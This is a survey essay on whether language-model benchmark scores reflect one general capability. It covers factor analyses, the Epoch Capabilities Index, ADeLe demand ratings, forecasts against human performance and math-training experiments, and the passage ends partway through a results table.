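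The reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI system from 2022. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, in units close to standard deviations, while the next best model scored 1.0. They account for more than three-quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mainly separates these two closely related models from the other 27. Burnell and colleagues also found that their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, although a second method gave much the same three factors.

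Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They took 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard in March 2024, removed near-duplicates and kept 591 models with scores on 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. A smaller factor covered knowledge and reading.

The correlations are higher than in people partly because models do not get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions, which leaves little random error in the scores. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The 12 tests were also more alike than those in a typical human battery, and none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

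Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence" because intelligence tests should present new problems, and a language model may have read a great deal about everything on the test. Its scores could then correlate for the same reason that a student who works hard at every subject gets good marks in all of them. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, though Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence for achievement may be stronger. Their data cannot answer this question because many of the tests cover school and professional knowledge.

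Newer samples also show a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. This contradicts the other studies less than it seems to, because the paper used a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. A rotation divides the same shared variance among the factors in a different way, and this one spreads any general factor over all eight instead of showing it as a single factor.

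The eight factors are more useful for showing which tasks go together. Competition mathematics shares a factor with writing faithful summaries, presumably because a small error spoils either one. School word problems belong partly to that factor and partly to one dominated by medical and other specialist questions. The factor for social and ethical judgement, the closest of the eight to a higher capability, is poorly defined, since no task loads above 0.38 on it. Its name also deserves the suspicion McDermott recommended, because language models proposed the labels from short descriptions of the tasks.

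*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with answers from more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. It compares six possible structures and favors one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. But size had little reliable effect on the separate factor for hard mathematics, so larger models in this sample were better at mathematics mainly because they were better overall.

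### Arithmetic as an indicator

How much an arithmetic score reveals depends on the other task. Among the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, scores on the school word problems of GSM8K had these correlations with other scores:

| Task | Correlation with school word problems |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.96 |
| Puzzles about patterns of abstract symbols | 0.87 |
| Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.67 |
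| Choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene | 0.50 |
| Questions from the US law school admission test | 0.45 |
| Summarising BBC news articles | 0.41 |
| Judging whether a film review is favourable | 0.12 |

Scores on word problems predicted scores on other mathematics and abstract puzzles very well, but predicted scores on summarising and judging tone poorly. The individual figures are uncertain, because with 29 models a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.7. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, when few could do much arithmetic.

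Ilić and Gignac report that mathematics was the strongest indicator of the general factor, and they compare this with the strength of arithmetic as an indicator in human tests. However, their mathematics indicator, which had a loading of 0.96, combined high-school statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. Two sets of elementary mathematics questions had the lowest average correlations with the other tests, at 0.53 and 0.59, while a set of health questions had the highest, at 0.83. The mathematics composite apparently had the highest loading because the statistical model assigned part of what the knowledge and reading tests share to a smaller factor specific to those tests.

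The elementary tests had only 41 and 51 questions, so random error lowered their correlations somewhat. Even so, the data support a claim about mathematics at roughly university level better than one about arithmetic.

Ilić and Gignac suggest that arithmetic is hard for language models because it takes precision, error correction over several steps, and careful handling of symbols, which also matter in other tasks. A model that does arithmetic well may therefore have had better training in general. This is plausible, but their correlations would look the same if developers with more money had improved arithmetic and other skills separately.

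Scores on graduate-level science questions also correlate more strongly with competition mathematics than with school arithmetic. After removing the effect of release dates, Krakauer found that GSM8K, a set of school word problems, correlated at 0.90 with a test of writing short programs but at only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Competition mathematics correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.86. Part of the difference is probably due to the best models solving nearly all the GSM8K problems, which leaves little variation in their scores.

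Krakauer also argues that models trade some abilities off against others, but his method would produce about the same average correlation without any trade-off. When he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Subtracting a component with nearly equal weights leaves each model with remainders that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. Only the pattern of which benchmarks still correlate positively, such as competition mathematics and graduate science, is informative.

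### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a single general score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* because few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, and no single benchmark can track progress for long. A benchmark can distinguish between models only when their scores fall between zero and saturation, and models pass through that range quickly.

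The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. In its simplest form,

expected score of m on b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores, which in 2025 came from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The resulting capability estimates allow comparisons even between models that have no benchmarks in common.

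The units are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score about 27 per cent and GPT-5 about 73 per cent. A model at 170 would score about 95 per cent, and further progress would barely raise the score. At the low end of the curve, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

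The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues call an oversimplification. If a model became much better at mathematics and somewhat worse at working out what users want, its index could still rise. Still, the assumption works well for the benchmarks that Epoch AI collects. In its comparison, the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks and a lowest correlation of 0.46, though part of this agreement is automatic because each benchmark contributes to the index.

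Epoch also compared the benchmarks with one another using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A mathematics test would therefore typically predict the order of models on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test would. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the gap of 0.11 is uncertain.

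Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in benchmark scores that a general factor leaves unexplained. The first component of Epoch's data explained only about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive. The second component was borderline statistically significant. It had high positive weights for tests of computer use and simulated office work, and negative weights for video understanding and the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

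Among models with the same general score, those that were better at simulated office work tended to be worse at very hard mathematics. This is one of the few comparisons between a narrow skill and something like a job, but it is fragile because many models had not taken every test. Epoch filled the gaps with estimates from models that had similar scores on other tests. This method assumes that scores on different tests are correlated, so it may make the table look more orderly than it is.

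### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and work on one does nothing for the others. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of the abilities.

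Suppose each of a model's scores is the sum of a common part, shared by all its scores, and a separate part for each benchmark. If the common part has three times the standard deviation of the separate parts, any two benchmarks correlate at 3²/(3² + 1²), or 0.90. This correlation is the same whether the common part is the model's underlying ability or the amount its developer spent on every skill, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two explanations.

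The worlds would produce different scores when a developer invests more in some capabilities than in others. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and by late 2025 its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world. The weakness did not last, since Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with guidance from Alpöge. It is unclear whether Claude's mathematics improved along with its other capabilities or because Anthropic began to invest in it.

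Maimon and colleagues also found that on seven of their eight factors, the best models were those whose training closely matched the tasks, and that size mattered little. For example, a model of about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored highest on graduate-level reasoning after training on scientific papers and science questions. But the open models in their sample had at most 27 billion parameters, and the sizes of most commercial ones are secret, so the study is not a strong test of how much size matters.

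The early history of language models favours the deep world. Developers trained these models only to predict ordinary web text, yet the models overtook specialised systems at one language task after another without anyone working on each task separately. The strong link between model size and the general factor in Hardy and colleagues' data also fits, because a developer can enlarge a model without choosing which skills to improve. This evidence is only suggestive, because larger models usually receive more training data as well.

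As a better test, Epoch proposed finding an unusual benchmark that no model had seen in training and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But outsiders do not know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for it. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks on which the best models fail, so the best-known examples are a biased sample.

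In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. It suggests that the underlying ability, if there is one, might be keeping reasoning coherent over long stretches of text. It also reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, and which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. This counts against the strictest version of the contingent world, in which models improve only at what somebody pays to improve.

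If scores correlate because the skills depend on a common underlying ability, gains in mathematics will come with gains in skills that no developer has worked on. If they correlate only because developers work on many skills at once, models may still improve broadly, but only in the areas developers pay for and only while the funding lasts.

### Release dates

Newer models tend to score higher on all benchmarks, and this alone makes the scores correlate. In Krakauer's data, release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72 per cent of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores. The correlations with date are the square roots of these figures, 0.69 and 0.85. Even if the two tests had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate at 0.69 × 0.85, or 0.58.

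Krakauer controlled for release date by comparing each model's score with the score expected for that date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. Release dates therefore explain part of the general factor but far from all of it.

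Ilić and Gignac's data support the same conclusion. The middle half of their models reached the leaderboard within about a hundred days of one another, so differences in date could have had little effect, yet the average correlation between scores was still 0.73. The models did differ greatly in size, from hundreds of millions to more than a hundred billion parameters, and size correlated with the general factor at 0.54.

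Krakauer also analysed four benchmarks separately for each period and found that the first component shrank after reasoning models arrived. These models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The last column shows the size that the first component exceeded in only 5% of shuffles of the scores.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Shuffled scores |
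|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | not reported |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | too few models |

He attributes the decline to specialisation. In 2023 every company was training larger models on more text, so all skills improved together. Later methods helped more with hard mathematics and science than with recall. If he is right, mathematics scores have become a worse guide to a model's other abilities while improving the most.

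The evidence for a decline is weak. The last figure, 64 per cent, comes from four models, and shuffled scores reach that level fairly often even with seven models. The fall from 92 to 80 per cent has more support, but the periods differ in length. Krakauer treats the time within each period as negligible, yet the second period lasted thirteen months, while scores on competition mathematics were rising by about 34 points a year. Part of that period's 92 per cent is therefore probably due to differences in release date. Models released within a few months of one another also have more similar scores, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely connected as before.

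When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first principal component of the four benchmarks consistently explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in scores. The large gap between the weak early models and the strong later ones hides any weaker correlation among the later ones. A company choosing between two current models can therefore infer less from a mathematics score than the pooled correlation suggests.

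### Shared training data and shared ancestors

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text. A model trained on more of this text will score higher in both history and algebra because the text covers both, so the two scores correlate even if neither subject helps with the other. Such a correlation would hold only for skills that models can learn from the text.

None of these studies varied only the training data, so they cannot show how much of the general factor comes from it. They do address a related problem, which is that many entries on public leaderboards are slightly altered copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues point out that counting these copies as independent makes results look more certain than they are. If 300 entries descend from three base models and barely differ from them, the sample is in effect three models. Two unrelated abilities will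 correlate above 0.9 in a sample of three about one time in seven.

Ilić and Gignac filtered their models in three ways, partly by comparing names, and got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. This suggests that obvious duplicates did not drive the results, but two models with quite different names can have the same ancestor. Hardy and colleagues took account of who had contributed each model, and the general factor remained closely linked to model size. Shared ancestry is therefore unlikely to explain the whole factor, although it makes a sample of thousands of models much less informative than the same number of unrelated models would be.

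### Benchmarks that developers know

Developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and some prepare their models for them. Putting benchmark scores ahead of the ability they are meant to measure is called "benchmaxxing". It can weaken correlations between scores, because when a company prepares a model for one benchmark, that score becomes a worse guide to the others. It can also strengthen them if the company prepares the model for all the famous benchmarks. Those scores then rise together and a general factor appears, even though the model may be no better at anything else.

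Hardy and colleagues found signs that the highest leaderboard ranks reflect more than general ability. When they ranked models by the general factor instead of the reported average, only one model from the top 1 per cent stayed there, while about 90 per cent of the models in the top 10 per cent remained in that group. Preparation for particular benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would random error, because the highest scores in any large group tend to include some good luck.

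Comparing benchmark scores with a different kind of evidence can reduce the problem. Maimon and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena (now called LMArena), where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73. The ratings correlated strongly with scores on school word problems but only weakly with scores on graduate-level science questions.

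This is some evidence that arithmetic scores help predict something that can't be graded with an answer key. But 13 models is a very small sample, and developers can also tune their models to please the website's users. The comparison cannot show whether the models people preferred were better at reasoning or merely more polished.

### How few of the benchmarks test higher capabilities

Most correlations in these studies are between narrow skills. Nearly all the tests use questions with definite answers that a program can check, so a high correlation between scores on algebra and medical questions is little evidence of whether algebra predicts judgement or planning. Results are less uniform for the few tests that come closer to measuring higher capabilities.

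*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and found that a single factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance in scores. The factor remained when the researchers controlled for performance on letter-string analogies, in which a model works out how one string of letters changes into another and applies the same change elsewhere. Creative tasks therefore have something in common beyond this kind of reasoning. The result does not show how well a mathematics score predicts creativity, because two sets of tests can each have a strong general factor and still correlate only modestly with each other.

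MuSR tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries, where the solver has to combine clues with common sense. Hardy and colleagues compared it with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After allowing for general ability, they found that models set up to follow instructions in a chat did much better on what was specific to IFEval but worse on what was specific to MuSR.

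The training may not have caused the loss, because Hardy and colleagues compared models that different people had built rather than copies of one model with and without the training. The relationship with MuSR was also much less consistent across their analyses than the one with IFEval. They call the loss a possible "alignment tax", meaning a drawback of making a model more obedient.

Factor studies cannot capture an ability that every model lacks or has equally, because a test can correlate with others only if its scores differ between models. Learning from experience is the clearest example. Epoch AI has models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly to see whether they improve with practice. They play reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement. As long as this is true of every model, scores for improvement will barely differ between models. A general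 factor can therefore look very broad simply because the analysis leaves out abilities that models lack.

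## Predicting results on tasks not yet tested

A correlation between algebra and planning scores describes models already tested on both, but a prediction has to hold for results that were not used to make it. Researchers usually check this by setting some results aside, fitting a formula to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results they set aside. Without this step, a good fit is weak evidence that the formula will predict new results, because a flexible enough formula can reproduce any table of scores, including the random errors in it.

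Researchers may want to predict how a new model will do on a task that older models have been tested on, or how a known model will do on a task that no model has been tested on. Results on a new task are harder to predict because there are no earlier results on it to learn from.

### From simple scores to complex tasks

Developers forecast performance with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Fitting one usually requires a family of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and most public families have only three to five members. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto got around this shortage by pooling 77 models from 21 families.

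They first reduced each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three principal components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which captured about 97 per cent of the variance. The first is roughly an overall average, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. They then predicted the score on a more complex task as

score = σ(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The values of α and the βs come from weaker models that have already tried the complex task. Within a family, the components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power, and families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount.

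Ruan and colleagues tested the formula on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's performance, even though they had fitted it only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming skill contributed most to the prediction. The formula also used results from small models to predict some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. When the researchers included enough models, these abilities followed smooth curves.

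This is good evidence that scores on short, checkable tests can predict success on longer tasks. But GPT-4 already existed, so although the researchers left it out of the fit, they were predicting a known result. They published their formulas so that the predictions could be tested more strictly on later models. Agent tasks that depend heavily on programming are also fairly similar to programming tests, so the result doesn't show that the same scores would predict judgement or an understanding of people.

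### Separating size, capability and error

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal components treat every difference between scores as a difference in capability. If some models get a benchmark's odd answer format wrong, those errors end up in the capability estimates. Factor analysis allows for such errors but ignores model size, so its main factor may largely measure how big the models are.

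Kearns's structured capabilities model includes both. In simplified form, with one capability, it is

capability = w × log(size) + individual variation

adjusted score = loading × capability + error.

The adjustment allows for guessing. If s is the score and c is the score a guesser would get, the adjusted score is essentially log((s − c)/(1 − s)). On yes-or-no questions, a score of 75 per cent is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, so it becomes 0, while 95 per cent becomes 2.2.

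Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes solving logic puzzles, detecting sarcasm and naming shapes from drawing code. He held back each task in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the held-back task to learn how scores depended on those capabilities, and used that relationship to predict the top 20 per cent.

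| Method | Average squared error on the top scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but if each task were a coin toss, it would do at least that well about 18 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of its average advantage comes from one task, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

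Both methods predicted results much better than size alone, so a model's scores on other tasks contain information that its size does not. The correlations between tasks support this, averaging 0.64 before Kearns removed the effect of size and 0.48 afterwards.

He also concludes that accounting for size removes a misleading dominant factor. An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance, while the structured model produced two large ones with 41 and 36 per cent. But a version with the adjusted scores and no size term gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the change probably comes from adjusting the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped curve.

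### How ADeLe rates questions and models

Like the factor studies, these methods miss any ability that all the models have or lack equally. The ADeLe Team therefore recommends defining the abilities beforehand. Its method, ADeLe, rates what each question demands and then looks at which demands a model can meet. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe the procedure:

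1. The researchers wrote rating instructions for 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.
2. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, which means one in a hundred at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.
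3. Fifteen language models answered the questions. For each level of each scale, the researchers calculated how often a model succeeded on questions whose other demands were no higher than that level.
4. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these success rates. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, and its 18 abilities make up its profile.
5. To predict the result on a new question, GPT-4o rates the question, and a program trained on the model's past successes and failures turns the ratings into a probability. The program also uses an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess.

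The scale for the amount of work distinguishes questions that are long from questions that require better reasoning. A model has more chances to make a mistake on ten simple additions than on one, but doesn't need to reason any better. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of questions by hand. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

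An example with invented numbers shows why the separate scales matter. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 2.5 in understanding other minds, and its chance of meeting a demand is σ(2 × (ability − demand)). Demands of zero are ignored, and if a task makes both demands, the model's chance of success is the product of the two chances.

| Task | Quantitative demand | Social demand | Chance of success |
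|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the interest on a loan | 3 | 0 | 95% |
| Judge how a proud colleague will take criticism | 0 | 4 | 5% |
| Divide an inheritance so that no heir feels cheated | 2 | 3 | 27% |

Better arithmetic improves the model's performance on a mixed task only while weak arithmetic is limiting that performance. If more training raises the model's quantitative ability to 6 and changes nothing else, its chance of dividing the inheritance well stays at 27 per cent, because it could already do the sums. Raising its social ability from 2.5 to 3.5 would increase the chance to 73 per cent.

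Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the estimates of many decision trees. It learns from the data how demands combine, rather than multiplying chances in this way.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues measured predictive accuracy mainly by AUROC. This is the probability that a question the model answered correctly received a higher predicted chance of success than one it answered wrongly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Predicting from a model's average score also gives 0.5, because every question then has the same predicted chance.

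They compared the demand ratings with two other predictors that used the text of the questions. One was a language model, Llama, fine-tuned to predict success, and the other used embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. On new questions from familiar tasks, the ratings scored 0.84, about the same as Llama. On new tasks, the ratings scored 0.81, compared with 0.79 for Llama and 0.74 for the embeddings. On new benchmarks, the ratings fell to 0.75, but the other two predictors fell much further.

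The predicted probabilities also differed from the actual success rates by only about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of correct predictions. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.851.

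Some of this success comes from features of the questions that have little to do with higher cognition. Zhou and colleagues attribute an important part of the predictability to how unusual, long or guessable a question is. They also chose questions with objective answers, left out tasks with several valid answers, and dropped about 12 per cent of the remaining questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree. Even the benchmarks that were new to the program therefore consisted of gradable questions, so the results don't show how well the method would predict performance on advice, negotiation or a month of independent work.

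ADeLe also does not infer a model's social ability from its arithmetic, since it measures both. The profiles do provide slight evidence of a connection. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were better than other models at quantitative and logical reasoning, and also at understanding other minds and picking out relevant information. Training on checkable problems could explain this if it also improved those other abilities, but the models differed in other ways too. The curve for understanding other minds is based on only 343 questions, compared with more than 3,000 for logical reasoning.

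### What common benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. They count it as specific if its average demand is below 2 on every scale it does not claim to measure. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

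MedCalcBench was meant to test medical calculation, but its questions varied enough only in how much attention and searching through text they required. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning was instead sensitive to knowledge of applied and social sciences. The ADeLe Team scored 14 benchmarks by the overlap between the scales each was meant to measure and those it was sensitive to. SciBench, a set of science problems, scored highest, at 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

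These percentages partly reflect the chosen thresholds. A test whose questions all demanded logical reasoning at level 4 would fail the sensitivity criterion because the level never varied, even though nobody could pass it without reasoning. Still, the ratings explain why one mathematics score can be a poor guide to another. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 90.5 per cent on the school word problems of GSM8K and 13.3 per cent on the hard version of OlymMATH, an olympiad benchmark. The model's quantitative ability was 4.5, while the quantitative demand was about 2 for typical GSM8K questions and around 4, sometimes 5, for the hard olympiad questions.

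### Forecasting when models will match people

ADeLe predicts what an existing model can do. To forecast future models, researchers have to extend a trend, and the trend depends on how many kinds of ability they track. Epoch AI's index gives each model a single score. No ranking based on a single score can fit both people and models, because most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

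A version of the index from August 2026 has four axes, and its expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − D).

Here g is the score from guessing, D is the benchmark's difficulty, the As are the four abilities of a person or model, and the ws are the benchmark's weights on those abilities. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best estimate. It treats nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts.

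Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, too few to determine the axes, so the fit needed two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and each model was expected to improve on its predecessor unless there was evidence against this. The second assumption is reasonable, but it builds some progress into a method for forecasting progress. With both assumptions, the four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis version.

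| Axis | Best models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above average humans, below experts | Level with a domain expert by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 |
| Long tasks ("agentic capabilities") | About level with a skilled generalist | Past a committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group | Not needed |
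| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested the newest models on them | None |

The separate axes show that models can lead people in one area without leading in another. Models had probably passed every human group on the science axis, which includes the advanced mathematics of FrontierMath, while experts were still ahead on puzzles. Even the science result is better evidence of broad recall than of the ability to do research. On one set of chemistry questions, people with a doctorate in the field scored only 43 per cent.

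The dates are very uncertain. They come from six of the analysis's ten runs. The other four fitted the scores equally well but placed the human groups differently, so that models were still below average humans on puzzles but would soon pass every group on long tasks. Even in the six main runs, the 95 per cent ranges extended as far as 2035. The projections also predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released that autumn. None of the four axes measures judgement about people or learning from long experience, so the forecast covers only some of the higher capabilities in dispute.

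### The objection that capability has no units

Extending a trend in capability assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal increases in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing capability scale has this property. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. But someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is not 50 per cent better at maths than someone who gets four, because the marks show only who is probably better, not by how much.

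In the Epoch index, the S-shaped curve determines how many units a rise in benchmark score counts as. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. If the curve were a straight line, the second rise would count as 1.65 times the first. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fits Epoch's data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

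Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem and worries more about the benchmarks, which developers design to separate the models available at the time. Epoch's index seemed to rise faster from mid-2024, when reasoning models arrived, but developers introduced many new reasoning benchmarks at about the same time. These separated models more sharply than older benchmarks did, which could have exaggerated the acceleration. He calls this evidence far from conclusive.

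Time horizons have the same difficulty, even though they are measured in minutes. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Counted in doublings, the gain is 1.3. The measurements don't show whether minutes or doublings are the right scale for capability.

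The objection also applies to ADeLe. Zhou and colleagues want a question at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3, but their own rule of thumb implies that a thousand times fewer people could answer it, and there is no basis for describing that difference as "twice". Their predictions do not depend on this claim, because a decision tree only checks whether a demand is above or below some level. Renumbering the levels as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

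Projected dates depend more on the choice of scale. Suppose the best model scored 1 a year ago and scores 2 now, and experts score 3. A straight line puts the crossing one year away. Squaring all the scores keeps everyone in the same order, but the model has then gone from 1 to 4 and experts are at 9, so a straight line puts the crossing a year and eight months away. Projecting a date therefore requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in ability, which the claim that models will eventually pass the experts on these tests doesn't require.

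The objection therefore doesn't apply to claims about order. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, where a model that solves half the problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. Lewis adds that people can also roughly rank the gaps when one is clearly larger than another. The objection also doesn't apply to forecasts of a score on a named test, provided nobody reads the points as amounts of general ability. Ruan and colleagues made this kind of forecast for GPT-4.

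Forecasters who predict concrete events don't have to decide how much capability a test score represents. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones, how much people use AI, and what they will pay for it, though these measures change more slowly than test scores and are harder to collect.

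## Training experiments with mathematics

Training experiments can show whether making a model better at mathematics makes it better at anything else, which even an accurate forecast may not show. However, a gain in another skill may come from something other than the mathematics the model learned.

Since 2025, several teams have trained models on mathematics alone and tested them on other tasks, mostly using small models whose parameters anyone can download. Scores on those tasks often rise but sometimes fall sharply, depending on the training method and the starting model.

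### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. The tests covered mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as coding and graduate-level science, and what the researchers call non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions. They compared each of 15 models with the model it was trained from. Fourteen had improved on the other reasoning tasks. On the non-reasoning tasks, five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had improved, while all nine trained by imitation (supervised fine-tuning) had got worse.

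The audit can't show that the training method caused this difference, because the two groups had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learned models started as base models, which have had only pretraining. Seven of the nine imitation models started from models that already followed instructions well, so their scores had further to fall. On one instruction-following test, an imitation model fell from 80.0 to 47.7 per cent, while a reinforcement-learned model of the same size rose from 47.4 to 48.4, so the two finished with nearly the same score.

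Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. They trained separate copies on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, using only those with correct final answers. Another copy made 16 attempts at each problem and received a reward for each correct final answer.

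The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, compares the attempts at a problem with one another. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

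| Benchmark | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | |
| AIME 2024 (school competition) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
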